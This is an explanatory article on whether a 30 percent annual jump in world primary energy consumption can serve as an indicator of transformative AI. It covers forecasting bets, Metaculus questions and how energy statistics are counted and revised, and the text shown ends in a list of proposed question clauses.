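# World energy consumption as an indicator of transformative AI

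## Transformative AI, primary energy and what makes a good indicator

World primary energy consumption is the total energy that people take each year from coal, oil, gas, uranium, rivers, wind and sunlight, counted before power stations and engines waste part of it. Energy agencies publish the figure annually, and in most years it rises by one or two percent. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence have proposed it as an indicator, meaning a published number that gives evidence of something harder to observe. They reason that if AI transforms the world economy, it will do so through many more factories, machines and computers, whose energy use should make the total rise sharply. The best-known version is met if consumption in any year exceeds 130 percent of the previous annual record.

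### What counts as transformative

The usual definition of transformative AI (TAI) comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It defines TAI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because this left much room for judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways. It could be able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could be able to perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, for roughly what it would cost to employ people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or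 autonomous weapons might be. Karnofsky still called this version "far from precise".

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encounter the definition confuse it with the smaller "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. To show how large a change the term implies, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

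Existing definitions of transformative AI (TAI) are too vague to settle bets or score forecasts, which need criteria agreed in advance, perhaps decades ahead. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed four definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has the same problem. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that software able to do "everything that a human can do" might have to outperform every human, the top tenth or only the median. Barnett thought it more useful to describe AI by its effects on the world, some of which appear in statistics that governments and institutes already collect.

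### The growth test and its critics

The most popular such statistic is gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, after inflation. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as the standard one. Under that definition, transformative AI is software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, so tenfold means about 30 percent. Barnett's 2023 definition has three tests: 30 percent growth in GWP, 30 percent growth in energy consumption, and a human catastrophe.

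A simple model in Barnett's framework shows how growth could become that fast. It assumes that the human brain performs about 10^15 computing operations a second and that a dollar buys about 4 × 10^17 of them, so brain-equivalent computing costs a dollar for 400 seconds, or about nine dollars an hour. If software could do as much useful work per operation as a brain does, and the world reinvested about 45 percent of its output in new computing hardware, growth would pass 30 percent a year without any further invention. The model leaves out anything that might slow the building of that hardware, including the supply of power.

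Some definitions use lower thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, and Rose Hadshar reported on a survey that defined TAI as any future in which GWP in some year exceeds 115 percent of the previous full-year peak. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions a definition of AGI that requires 10 percent world growth.

Cotra defines transformative AI by what the software would do if people used it wherever it was profitable. The statistical definitions omit this condition. Published output measures only what the software has done so far, within the limits set by regulation, cautious firms and slow construction. Software can therefore meet Cotra's definition years before published output reflects its effects.

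Kokotajlo's objection goes further, holding that the date that matters to people worried about AI is the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. That could come well before growth picks up. An AI system might be clever enough to win a political struggle but still cost too much to replace ordinary workers. Rival powers might also keep their best systems to themselves, so that little of the technology reaches the market. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European expansion. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output did not begin to climb steeply until around 1850. Kokotajlo does not claim that the order must be the same with AI, only that growth and the point of no return are loosely connected.

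A transformation does not have to be fast. An economy that grows by 1 percent a year for 150 years ends up less than five times its original size, yet machines could take over most of its decisions in that time. Even the industrial revolution would not pass a growth test, since world output grew by less than 2 percent a year in the decades around 1800, far below any of the thresholds. A growth test therefore detects only TAI that makes output grow very fast, and using it as a definition excludes the other kinds. An energy test has the same limit, and it also works only if the extra output takes a lot of energy to produce.

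### Primary energy, final energy and electricity

Climate Interactive's *What is the difference between primary energy demand and final energy consumption* defines primary energy as the total energy of the raw source and final energy as what end users consume. The gap between them is large for coal-fired electricity. If a power station burns coal containing 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, about two-thirds of that is lost as waste heat, according to Ritchie and Rosado's *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (2026), leaving 100 kWh of electricity. If the wires then lose 8 kWh, a lamp at the other end draws 92 kWh. The 300 kWh are primary energy and the 92 kWh are final energy. Only part of the final energy becomes light, which energy analysts call useful energy, and the rest warms the room.

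Electricity makes up about 22 percent of the world's final energy (Evans and Nam, 2026, *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*). Most of the rest is fuel that people burn directly in engines, boilers and furnaces. A surge in electricity demand can therefore be large for power companies but barely visible in total primary energy. The effect also depends on how the electricity is generated. Under current counting rules, 100 kWh of electricity adds 100 kWh to primary energy if it comes from solar panels and 300 kWh if it comes from coal.

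Statisticians give world totals in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kWh, or in exajoules (EJ), each about 278 TWh. In 2022 the world used about 180,000 TWh of primary energy, including the firewood, dung and crop waste that poorer households burn. The Energy Institute, whose annual tables are the most widely used, counts only traded fuels and modern renewables. Its total for 2022 was 604 EJ, or 168,000 TWh, as quoted in Stellantis' *Taking Stock* (2023). Its latest figure, from the *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), is just over 600 EJ for 2025, or about 167,000 TWh. Consumption grew between those years, but the institute changed how it accounts for wind, solar and hydropower, which hid the growth.

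Energy use rose by 10 EJ in 2025. Passing the 30 percent threshold would have required a rise of about 180 EJ, more than the energy in all the coal the world burned that year (166 EJ, according to Evans and Nam).

### How fast 30 percent is

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is about 35 years at 2 percent growth and about 2.6 years at 30 percent.

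| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (world energy in 2025) | 41 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% (roughly, the world economy) | 23 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

World energy use would have to grow by 30 percent in one year to meet the threshold. At its 2025 pace, that much growth would take between 15 and 16 years.

The test is peak-relative: it compares energy use with the highest earlier year, so that a recovery isn't mistaken for a boom. Energy use rose by 5.5 percent in 2021, according to the Energy Institute's *Energy system struggles in face of geopolitical and environmental crises*, but much of that made up for the pandemic slump. The gain over the 2019 peak was about 2 percent.

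### Five tests for an indicator

A usable indicator must be resolvable, meaning that a named source can later settle the question without dispute. Energy does well on this. Our World in Data's *Total energy supply* (2026), a public data page, has a world series from 1800 to 2025 and lists its next update for June 2027. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at 1.3 percent, while the Energy Institute puts it at 1.7 percent. This difference would matter to a bet on 1.5 percent growth but hardly at all to a bet on 30 percent.

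The indicator should also produce few false positives, cases in which it fires although no TAI has arrived. The main protection against them is a high threshold. Kokotajlo considers what besides AI could speed up the world economy and finds space mining, fusion power and 3D printing all unlikely to do so within twenty years. But a high threshold also produces more false negatives, cases in which TAI arrives without setting off the indicator.

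The test would also be slow to confirm a boom. Suppose energy growth speeds up from 2 percent to 4 percent in 2027, 8 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029 and 30 percent in 2030. By the end of 2029 the world would be using 29 percent more energy than in 2026, but the test would not yet have been met. The Energy Institute publishes each year's total the following June, so confirmation would come in mid-2031, about four and a half years after the boom began. That delay is acceptable for settling a bet, but too long for a government that wants a warning.

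Last, a good indicator lets its users identify what caused a change and whether the outcome is good or bad. The 15 percent growth definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey does not specify a cause, so a boom from cheap fusion would count as transformative AI. Energy totals have the same flaw, since a 30 percent rise could come from factories that make everyone rich or from machines that no longer obey humans.

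An indicator that rarely gives false alarms can still miss transformative AI, as the survey Hadshar reported illustrates. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute polled 78 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13 percent, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. But their median probability of growth above 15 percent by the same year was 3.8 percent.

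In 1,000 possible futures with those proportions, AGI arrives by 2070 in 130 and the growth test fires in 38. If we assume for illustration that the test fires by accident in one in a thousand of the 870 futures without AGI, about one of the 38 is a false alarm and the other 37 are genuine. Anyone who sees the test fire can then be about 97 percent sure that AGI has arrived. But the test misses 93 of the 130 futures with AGI, or 72 percent. In some of these the test is only late, since AGI that arrives in 2068 has little time to raise growth by 2070.

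Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, and the 59 experts in the same survey differed more from the superforecasters on growth than on AGI. The experts gave 25 percent for AGI and 16 percent for the growth test, so on the same assumptions the test would miss a little over a third of the cases in which AGI arrives. For the superforecasters, though, reaching 2070 without a growth alarm should lower the probability that AGI has arrived only from 13 percent to just under 10.

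## The 2023 definition and bets that used a 30 percent rise in energy use

The 30 percent energy test appears in a footnote to Barnett's compute-based framework. The footnote defines the year of TAI as the first year after 2022 in which at least one of these things happens:

- GWP exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak.
- World primary energy consumption does the same.
- Fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive on Earth.

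Barnett based the output clause on the framework's main argument, that AI will matter chiefly by automating labour and that this will probably set off a "productivity explosion". He included the energy clause in case AI transforms the world quickly but GDP statistics don't show it, for instance because they measure output very badly. The population clause covers a catastrophe that happens without an economic boom, such as the "hard takeoff" described by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Epoch's researchers thought this less than 20 percent likely, but Barnett found it hard not to call such an event transformative.

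Since meeting any one clause satisfies the definition, the energy clause can make the year of TAI earlier but not later. It removes some false negatives and adds some false positives. None of the clauses mentions AI, so a war or pandemic that killed seven people in eight would also meet the definition.

### Sanders's objection

Barnett put the chance of TAI before 2043 at 47 percent. He based this mostly on a model of when a developer could afford a large enough training run, with a central estimate that the run would take 10^32 computing operations using 2023 algorithms. But under the definition, TAI arrives when world statistics jump, and a finished training run doesn't cause that by itself.

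Ted Sanders, then a research engineer at OpenAI, called this step a "giant missing link". He thought the first AGI would probably be very expensive and very uneven, better than people at some things and worse at others. It might then need years or decades of improvement before output or energy use rose by 30 percent in a year. Sanders argued that by leaving this step out, Barnett had in effect treated the rise as certain once AGI existed.

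*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), draws the same distinction. It sets a high bar for transformative AGI, which must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and already be deployed at scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the ones before, and got 0.4 percent. The least likely step, at 16 percent, was running an AGI at less than $25 an hour per human equivalent. They put the probability of cheap, capable robots at 60 percent and that of a massive expansion of chip and power production at 46 percent. They conceded that almost any calculation of this form gives a low number, but thought they had accounted for how success at one step changes the odds of the others. For example, they expected a world on course for AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than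 today, but also to face higher risks of war and restrictive regulation.

Barnett replied that the forecast already had a tail stretching many decades to allow for high costs, regulation, fine-tuning and safety testing. Barnett also doubted that running costs would be prohibitive. At 2023 prices, computing equivalent to a brain would cost about as much as a human worker (nine dollars an hour in Barnett's growth model). The cost could be lower because intellectual work may need only the cerebral cortex, which Barnett put at about a fifth of the brain's computing, and because the brain may be two to ten times larger than a well-trained system would have to be. Together, these two factors would cut the cost to between 18 and 90 cents an hour.

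Most of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Barnett's 10^15. At the price in Barnett's model, 10^20 operations a second would cost $900,000 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that an AGI might need 10,000 times less computing than a brain, which would bring the cost down to $90 an hour, and that hardware might become up to a hundred times cheaper. They therefore thought $25 an hour was possible but unlikely.

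Sanders's complaint about the missing step concerns the forecast, and a longer tail can address it. The claim that AGI could exist for years before energy use jumps concerns the indicator, because the energy test would give a false negative throughout those years. A longer tail would bring the predicted date closer to the date on which the test is met, but it would not make the test detect AGI any sooner.

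Barnett accepted that there would be a delay. In the same discussion, Barnett guessed that pre-training would take three to nine months, fine-tuning and safety evaluation another six to twelve, and deployment one to three years, because companies would have to build hardware and people would have to change how they work. On these figures, growth above 30 percent would arrive one to three years after the software is finished, even without regulation. Barnett had made a related point in 2020, in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay against GDP as a measure. The comment quoted a summary of earlier research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which said that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo require costly restructuring, so they may lower output at first. The output measured in the definition might therefore fall before it rises. Total energy use might not,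 since factories use power while being refitted, but nobody in the exchange raised this.

Two other replies, from Thomas Larsen and Lukas Finnveden, describe a scenario that the energy test would miss for longer. Barnett had calculated that all the world's AI chips in 2023 could run about ten million brain-equivalents, too few to transform an economy with three billion workers. Larsen and Finnveden answered that the automation of AI research was what mattered. There were at most a few hundred thousand human AI researchers, so ten million automated ones would outnumber them by more than thirty to one. The automated researchers would run on chips already installed, so world energy use would barely change while they worked.

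### The terms of the bets

Barnett and Sanders turned their disagreement into a bet, which Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023) quotes. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, either real GWP or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak in any single year. Sanders then pays Barnett the current market value of $4,000 worth of VOO, an S&P 500 index fund, bought at the closing price on 1 July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett pays Sanders the current value of $1,000 worth, bought at the same price. The bet omits the population clause, presumably because a bet on it would be hard to collect.

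Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, then made a similar bet with Barnett, but without the energy clause. If real GWP passes the 130 percent mark by the same date, Caplan pays Barnett the current value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 at the closing price on 27 July 2023. Otherwise Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 invested on the same terms. If either of them dies first, the bet is cancelled. Caplan used shares because he thought that, if Barnett is right, $2,000 in cash will be a trivial sum by 2043.

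Both bets were at odds of four to one, which break even at a probability of 20 percent. These odds are weak evidence of what the parties believed. With a probability of 47 percent, Barnett could have accepted nearly even money, and if Sanders's 0.4 percent applied to the terms of the bet, Sanders could have offered 249 to one. Money would also be worth less to someone who won a bet on explosive growth, because almost everyone would be rich.

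The odds are the same with and without the energy clause, so Barnett gave up nothing to get it from Sanders. The clause matters only if energy use jumps by 30 percent in a year and measured output doesn't, in which case Barnett would collect from Sanders and pay Caplan.

Caplan's reasons for betting against Barnett suggest that such a future is unlikely. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks in resources, distribution, technology and above all politics, where getting building permits can take a decade. (Caplan asks how GWP could "more than double in a year", though the bet needs only a 30 percent rise.) Caplan's example is nuclear power, which regulation has held back for decades. If permits can stop an economic boom, they can also stop power stations from being built, so neither the output clause nor the energy clause would be met.

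The terms that Caplan quotes don't specify a data source for output or energy. They also don't specify whether a jump during 2042 counts, since the statistics for that year will appear only in 2043. It is also unclear which price of the fund to use, because 1 July 2023 was a Saturday and the fund had no closing price that day.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a newer bet with much more precise terms. It was made in August 2026 between a group including the philosopher William MacAskill, which staked $60,000 in total on fast growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who staked $240,000 against it. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. The agreement specifies the official data series and which estimate to use in a close call. Later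 revisions cannot reopen the bet, and a neutral arbiter will settle any dispute. Only humans count as persons, so the result would stand even if statisticians began to include AI systems in the population. The odds are again four to one. The bet has no energy clause, and because it relies on one country's GDP per person, it is vulnerable to the mismeasurement that worried Barnett.

### What forecasters expect

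The forecasting website Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, asks them when annual world energy use will first be more than 30 percent above its previous record. As of December 2024, 39 people had answered, and their combined median was August 2082. A quarter of the probability lay before mid-December 2040 and another quarter after March 2196.

For economic output, the closest equivalent is the Metaculus question *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will* (2024). In November 2025, its 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning, which leaves a 15 percent chance of a 30 percent jump in GWP by the start of 2043.

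According to these forecasts, the energy test is at least 10 percentage points more likely than the output test to be met by the early 2040s. If the same people had made both forecasts at the same time, they would have to give at least a 10 percent chance to energy use jumping when measured output doesn't. Barnett wrote the energy clause for that case. But a probability that high is strange, because energy use normally grows more slowly than output, which ought to make the energy test harder to pass.

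The forecasts more plausibly differ because they were made eleven months apart by small groups that may hardly overlap, and because one used a date and the other a yes or no. The date format can also distort a forecast. When Barnett drew the framework's forecast on Metaculus, the sliders could not show a probability that stays near zero until 2026 and then climbs steeply. In successive versions, the chance of TAI before 2030 went from 2 percent to 5 percent and then to 18 percent, and Barnett said that most of the change came from finding a better compromise within the tool's limits.

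Forecasts of an energy boom probably have a similar shape. Someone might expect AI to cause a boom within twenty years or never, and the sliders would then spread the probability of "never" over a century and a half. The median of 2082 may fall in a period when few of the forecasters expect a boom. The early quartile, 2040, is a better guide to what they think about AI, though with 39 people it could move several years if a few changed their minds.

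Another question, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024), is closer to Sanders's objection because it assumes AGI. Its 19 forecasters gave a median of about 425,000, almost certainly in terawatt-hours, since the world now uses about 180,000 TWh a year. The middle half of the forecast ran from 232,000 to 1.65 million.

Suppose AGI arrives while consumption is still near 180,000 TWh. Reaching the median in five years would take average growth of about 19 percent a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards but would not meet the test unless most of the growth came in one or two years. The test is certain to be met only if consumption grows by more than 1.3^5, or 3.7 times, because growth in at least one of the five years must then exceed 30 percent. Consumption would have to reach about 670,000 TWh, which lies between the forecast's median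 and its upper quartile, so these forecasters give a rise that large a probability between a quarter and a half. In the lower quarter of their forecast, energy use five years after AGI is at most 29 percent above today's level in total, and AGI has barely affected it.

### Energy as a backstop for GDP

Barnett's case for the energy clause depends on GDP going wrong in ways that energy statistics don't. This can happen because real GDP is an average. Its growth rate is, roughly,

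g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ,

where each g on the right is the growth in the quantity of one good and each s is that good's share of total spending. A good that people get free has a share of zero. A good that becomes very cheap can lose most of its share just as its quantity explodes. Energy totals have no such weights, and a kilowatt-hour counts the same whatever people would pay for the result.

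| What GDP can miss | Would it show in energy use? |
|---|---|
| Free digital services | Barely: only the power for computers and networks |
| Goods that become very cheap | Yes, if making them takes a lot of energy |
| Rapid growth in old goods while spending moves to new ones | Yes, on the same condition |
| Output that machines make for machines, outside any market | Yes, if someone records the energy |
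| Longer and healthier lives | No |

People disagree about how much GDP misses when prices collapse. John Wentworth's *What do GDP growth curves really mean* (2021) argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised, such as housing, so its smooth curve is almost no guide to how smoothly AI will arrive. One reply defended the method, arguing that people keep spending on a cheap good if they value having more of it, so if its weight in the average collapses, extra units were not worth much to them. The reply seems right about welfare, at least for small changes, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know whether the physical economy has exploded. A millionfold rise in a factory's output would matter to that forecaster even if nobody much needed the product.

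In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell describes an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by only 1 percent a year. As people become sated with food, they spend a growing share of their income on music, so GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Yet there is exactly as much food as there would have been without the invention, and everybody is better off. If each meal takes a fixed amount of energy and quartets take almost none, energy use keeps growing by nearly 5 percent a year, and so reflects the growth in food production that GDP growth misses.

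Trammell thinks something like this could happen after full automation, with self-replicating robots producing vast amounts of existing goods while spending shifts to new ones. Trammell also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds back GDP before its growth has risen more than tenfold. Including the slower outcomes under full automation, Trammell reaches a 50 percent chance that growth never rises more than tenfold. Ten times today's rate is about 30 percent, so on Trammell's numbers Barnett's output clause has about an even chance of ever being met, even though Trammell expects full automation to happen. Some futures that never meet the output clause would still meet the energy clause. Those in which natural resources are the bottleneck probably would not, since whatever limits output may also limit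 energy.

Even so, Trammell recommends energy consumption only as an index of how quickly humanity uses up the resources within its eventual reach. To track how well off people are, Trammell suggests measures based on interest rates and the value people put on staying alive. A reply to Wentworth gives the example of a very cheap pill that adds thirty healthy years to everyone's life. If a company sold one, the healthcare industry might collapse and measured growth could turn negative. Energy use would not reflect the benefit either.

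The energy clause is most useful as a backstop for production that no person buys or sells. GDP counts a robot when a company buys it, but it could miss robots that other robots build for their own use. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that, in this separate bet, Caplan will take such "weird" production into account. The energy clause doesn't require anyone to put a price on this production, but agencies that collect energy figures from governments and companies could also miss machines running on their own solar panels.

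A hidden boom would have to be very large to trigger the clause. Thirty percent of 180,000 TWh is 54,000 TWh. A robot drawing one kilowatt continuously would use 8,760 kWh a year, so the world would have to add about six billion robots running on solar power in a single year to pass the threshold. If they ran on coal power, about two billion would be enough, because the statistics would also count the power stations' waste heat.

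## How world energy use is counted and published

Officials in each country report what their country produces, imports and burns. A few organisations add up these reports, estimate whatever is missing and publish a world total. Their accounting choices affect how large a boom in energy use would look in the figures, and their publication schedules determine when it would appear.

### From national returns to a world total

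The International Energy Agency (IEA) collects many of the reports itself. According to the documentation for its *World Energy Balances* (2025), governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fill in five questionnaires a year, on oil, natural gas, coal, renewables and waste, and electricity and heat. Most other European governments use the same forms. For the remaining countries, the IEA uses official data where they exist and estimates the rest. A country's supply is its production plus imports, minus exports and the fuel it sells to international ships and aircraft, adjusted for changes in stocks. The world total includes the fuel sold to those ships and aircraft, so it is larger than the sum of the countries' supplies.

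The *Statistical Review of World Energy*, which the Energy Institute took over from the oil company BP in 2023, contains only government and published data, according to the institute's *About us* page. Government and BP offices fill in annual forms, and a consultancy compiles the tables. The IEA supplies some of the data, and Our World in Data takes its recent figures from the institute, so the three organizations' world totals are not independent measurements. China accounts for 27 percent of the world total in the *Statistical Review of World Energy 2025*, and a serious error in China's reported data could end up in all three totals.

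The IEA published the first estimate for 2025 in April 2026, using monthly returns, live data from grid operators and its own market reports. The institute's tables followed on 30 June, with the press release *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). Full national accounts take much longer. In April 2025 the IEA released balances up to 2023 for 71 countries and scheduled the world data for July, about nineteen months after the end of 2023. The IEA's *Electricity information* (2026) describes the same lag for electricity. The world tables of July 2025 were complete only to 2023, and the agency had to estimate some of the 2024 figures.

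Both organisations revise past years in every edition. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2025* (2025) put growth in 2024 at 2.2 percent, and a year later the agency lowered this to 2.0 percent. That change is too small to affect a 30 percent test, but figures for single countries can be much less accurate. Ukraine's recorded coal output drops after 2013 because the IEA lacks data from some regions, and the agency notes that actual production did not fall in the same way. A war that cut off data from a large country could cause a similar false drop in the world total until someone filled the gap with an estimate.

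Careless comparisons of published totals could cause larger errors than revisions do. The Energy Institute's world totals are 580.28 EJ for 2023 and 592.22 EJ for 2024, a rise of 2.1 percent, but the institute reports growth of 1.8 percent because it adjusts for the leap year. The IEA, which also counts firewood and other untraded fuels, gives 646 EJ for 2024. Comparing the IEA's total for 2025 (655 EJ) with the institute's for 2024 would give a false growth rate of 11 percent, more than a third of the way to the threshold.

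### Three ways to count a solar panel

Coal, oil and gas enter the accounts as the heat they release when burned. A solar panel burns nothing, so statisticians need a rule for converting its electricity into primary energy. The usual rules all have the same form,

P = E / η,

where E is the electricity generated, η is an assumed efficiency and P is the primary energy that goes into the total. They differ only in the value of η.

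Under the direct method, η is 1 for every source other than fossil fuels, so the accounts count the electricity itself. Under the substitution method, η is the average efficiency of fossil-fuel power stations, about 0.38 to 0.41, and P is the fuel those stations would have needed to generate the same electricity. Total energy supply, the measure that the IEA and the Energy Institute now use, counts energy in the first form that people could put to several uses. For solar panels, wind turbines and dams, this is electricity, so η is 1. For a nuclear reactor it is heat, and the Energy Institute's *Methodology* (2025) sets η at 0.33. For geothermal power, which uses low-quality steam, η is 0.10.

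The table applies each rule to 1,000 TWh of electricity. The substitution column uses an η of 0.4, and the coal row assumes power stations are one-third efficient.

| Source of 1,000 TWh of electricity | Direct method (TWh) | Substitution method (TWh) | Total energy supply (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, wind or hydropower | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear | 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Geothermal | 1,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
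| Coal | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Ritchie (2021), in *What's the difference between direct and substituted primary energy?*, calls the substitution adjustment fairly crude but thinks it gives a better idea of how much each source contributes to the energy mix. The IEA once used a version of it but gave it up for several reasons. The right value of η depends on which power station the solar panel displaces, which is hard to establish. The method also made little sense for countries that run mostly on hydropower, and it counted conversion losses that never physically occurred.

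These are good reasons for a statistical agency, but a forecaster watching for an AI boom needs an indicator that rises by about the same amount for the same growth in factories and computers, whatever powers them. The substitution method comes close, counting 2,500 TWh for solar and 3,000 for coal. Under total energy supply, a boom powered by coal looks three times as large as the same boom powered by solar.

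### The Energy Institute's change of method in 2025

The Energy Institute used the substitution method until 2024 and switched to total energy supply in its 2025 edition. It explained that the old method suited a world that ran almost entirely on fossil fuels, and that the new one matches United Nations guidelines and IEA practice. Because of the switch, the record of 592 EJ that the institute announced for 2024 was lower than the record of 620 EJ that *A year of record highs in an energy hungry world* reported for 2023.

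The institute also recalculated the earlier years, and its new total for 2023 was 580 EJ, 6 percent lower than the old one. The figures for solar, wind and hydropower fell by about 60 percent, while the figure for nuclear power rose by about a fifth. Ordinary revisions may account for a little of the difference between the two totals, since they come from successive editions.

A question that kept the old record as its peak would now be harder to satisfy, because it would require 1.3 × 620 = 806 EJ, which is 39 percent above the recalculated total for 2023. Comparing a recalculated peak with a later total from the substitution method could instead cause a false alarm. If wind, solar and hydropower make up a share s of total energy supply, going back to that method would multiply the total by about 1 + 1.5s, ignoring nuclear power. The share is now about 6 percent, so the false rise would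 be under 10 percent. At a share of 20 percent it would be 30 percent, which could meet the threshold even if energy use had not changed. No agency has proposed going back, and taking both years' totals from the same edition avoids the problem.

A solar boom also looks smaller under the current method, even when all the figures come from one edition. If the world had added 30,000 TWh of solar electricity in one year on top of its 2023 energy use, roughly doubling its electricity generation, primary energy would have risen by 44 percent under the substitution method and by 19 percent under the current one. Barnett and Sanders made their bet in 2023, when the institute still used the substitution method, and didn't specify a series. In this example, the choice of series would decide whether Barnett won.

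The amount of new electricity that would meet the threshold depends heavily on its source. If energy use is measured as total energy supply, meeting the threshold starting from 2023 would take about 48,000 TWh of extra solar electricity in a single year, but only 16,000 TWh from coal or nuclear power and less than 5,000 TWh from geothermal. With the substitution method, about 21,000 TWh of solar electricity would have been enough.

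The change has already affected forecasting questions. On the prediction market Manifold, *When will global energy consumption exceed 200 thousand TWh?* depends on Our World in Data's series, which stood at 178,899 TWh for 2022 when the question opened. One trader's trend line rose by about 2,300 TWh a year and passed 200,000 TWh in 2031. Our World in Data adopted the new method in August 2026. By then, the Energy Institute's figure for 2022 had fallen from 604 to 571 EJ, a drop of about 9,000 TWh, which would delay the crossing on that trend line by about four years. A tournament that Metaculus launched in 2022 is vulnerable to the same problem. It asked for forecasts of world primary energy use per person as far ahead as 2122, also with Our World in Data as the source. The organisers chose data that were updated often, but none of their selection criteria covered changes of definition.

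Choosing the old series by name would not have been safe either. The Energy Institute promised in 2025 to keep publishing it online but had stopped by August 2026, according to Ritchie and Rosado.

### Electric motors and heat pumps

Primary energy can also fall when people replace engines and boilers with electric machines without changing how they live. Ritchie estimates that electric cars are about four times as efficient as petrol and diesel cars. If a fleet burns 100 TWh of petrol, an electric fleet could make the same journeys on about 25 TWh of electricity. Ignoring losses in refineries and power lines, primary energy then falls by 75 percent if the electricity is solar and by 25 percent if it comes from coal. Heat pumps have a similar effect because they take much of their heat from the air or the ground, and the IEA leaves that heat out of its balances unless it is sold.

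Evans and Nam quote the Energy Institute as expecting primary energy demand to fall as the world electrifies. The potential effect is large, because about two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, leaving roughly 200 EJ of useful energy out of 600. If the world ran entirely on solar and wind power without any losses, energy services could triple before total energy use passed today's level, and would have to grow almost fourfold to meet the 30 percent threshold. Real motors, batteries and power lines lose energy, so these multiples are upper limits.

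Electrification has been too slow to matter much to a test that compares one year with the previous peak. The IEA estimates that the solar, wind and nuclear power, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided 35 EJ of fossil fuel use in 2025. The amount avoided has therefore grown by an average of about 6 EJ a year, or 1 percent of world supply. The net saving is smaller because the electricity that replaced the fuel also counts as energy use. However, ordinary growth in energy use is not much larger than this, so electrification could hide a moderate acceleration for years. Electrification could also speed up in a boom if automated factories produced cheap electric vehicles and heat pumps as well as robots.

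A measure of useful energy would avoid this problem, but Ritchie and Rosado report that no open international dataset of it exists. Electricity generation is easier to find and doesn't depend on η. But it excludes fuel that people burn directly, and it rises when drivers switch to electric cars, so it would need its own threshold.

### Energy that nobody reports

Because the IEA starts from production and trade, it can count fuel without knowing who burned it. Diesel for a secret military base comes out of a refinery and appears in the total even if nobody reports the base. The agency's rules exclude naval fuel from the international shipping category, but it still belongs in the accounts under another heading. Governments can withhold some detail. Ukraine's statistics office, for example, keeps some refinery output confidential, and in its 2022 edition the IEA began to mark the country's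 petrol and diesel production from 2018 onwards as confidential. The tables may also miss some illegal or informal fuel use.

Electricity that people generate and use in the same place is easier to miss, because no one buys or sells fuel. The IEA asks countries to report it, including power that companies generate for their own use, so a data centre with its own solar farm should appear in the national return. In its 2026 review, the Energy Institute added a table of solar capacity that is off the grid or on the customer's side of the meter. Both the return and the table depend on someone knowing that the panels exist.

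The accounts cover national territories plus international ships and aircraft, so power generated in space has no obvious place in them. If a company ran computers in orbit on their own solar panels, the electricity would probably not appear in any country's balance. The omission would be serious only at a very large scale. Thirty percent of today's world energy total is about 50,000 TWh a year, or a continuous 5.7 terawatts, while all the world's power stations together now average about 3.7 terawatts.

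### Clauses for a careful question

A question about a 30 percent rise could avoid most of these problems with wording like this:

- **Source.** The figures come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*. If the institute stops publishing it, the IEA's *World Energy Balances* replace it for every year.
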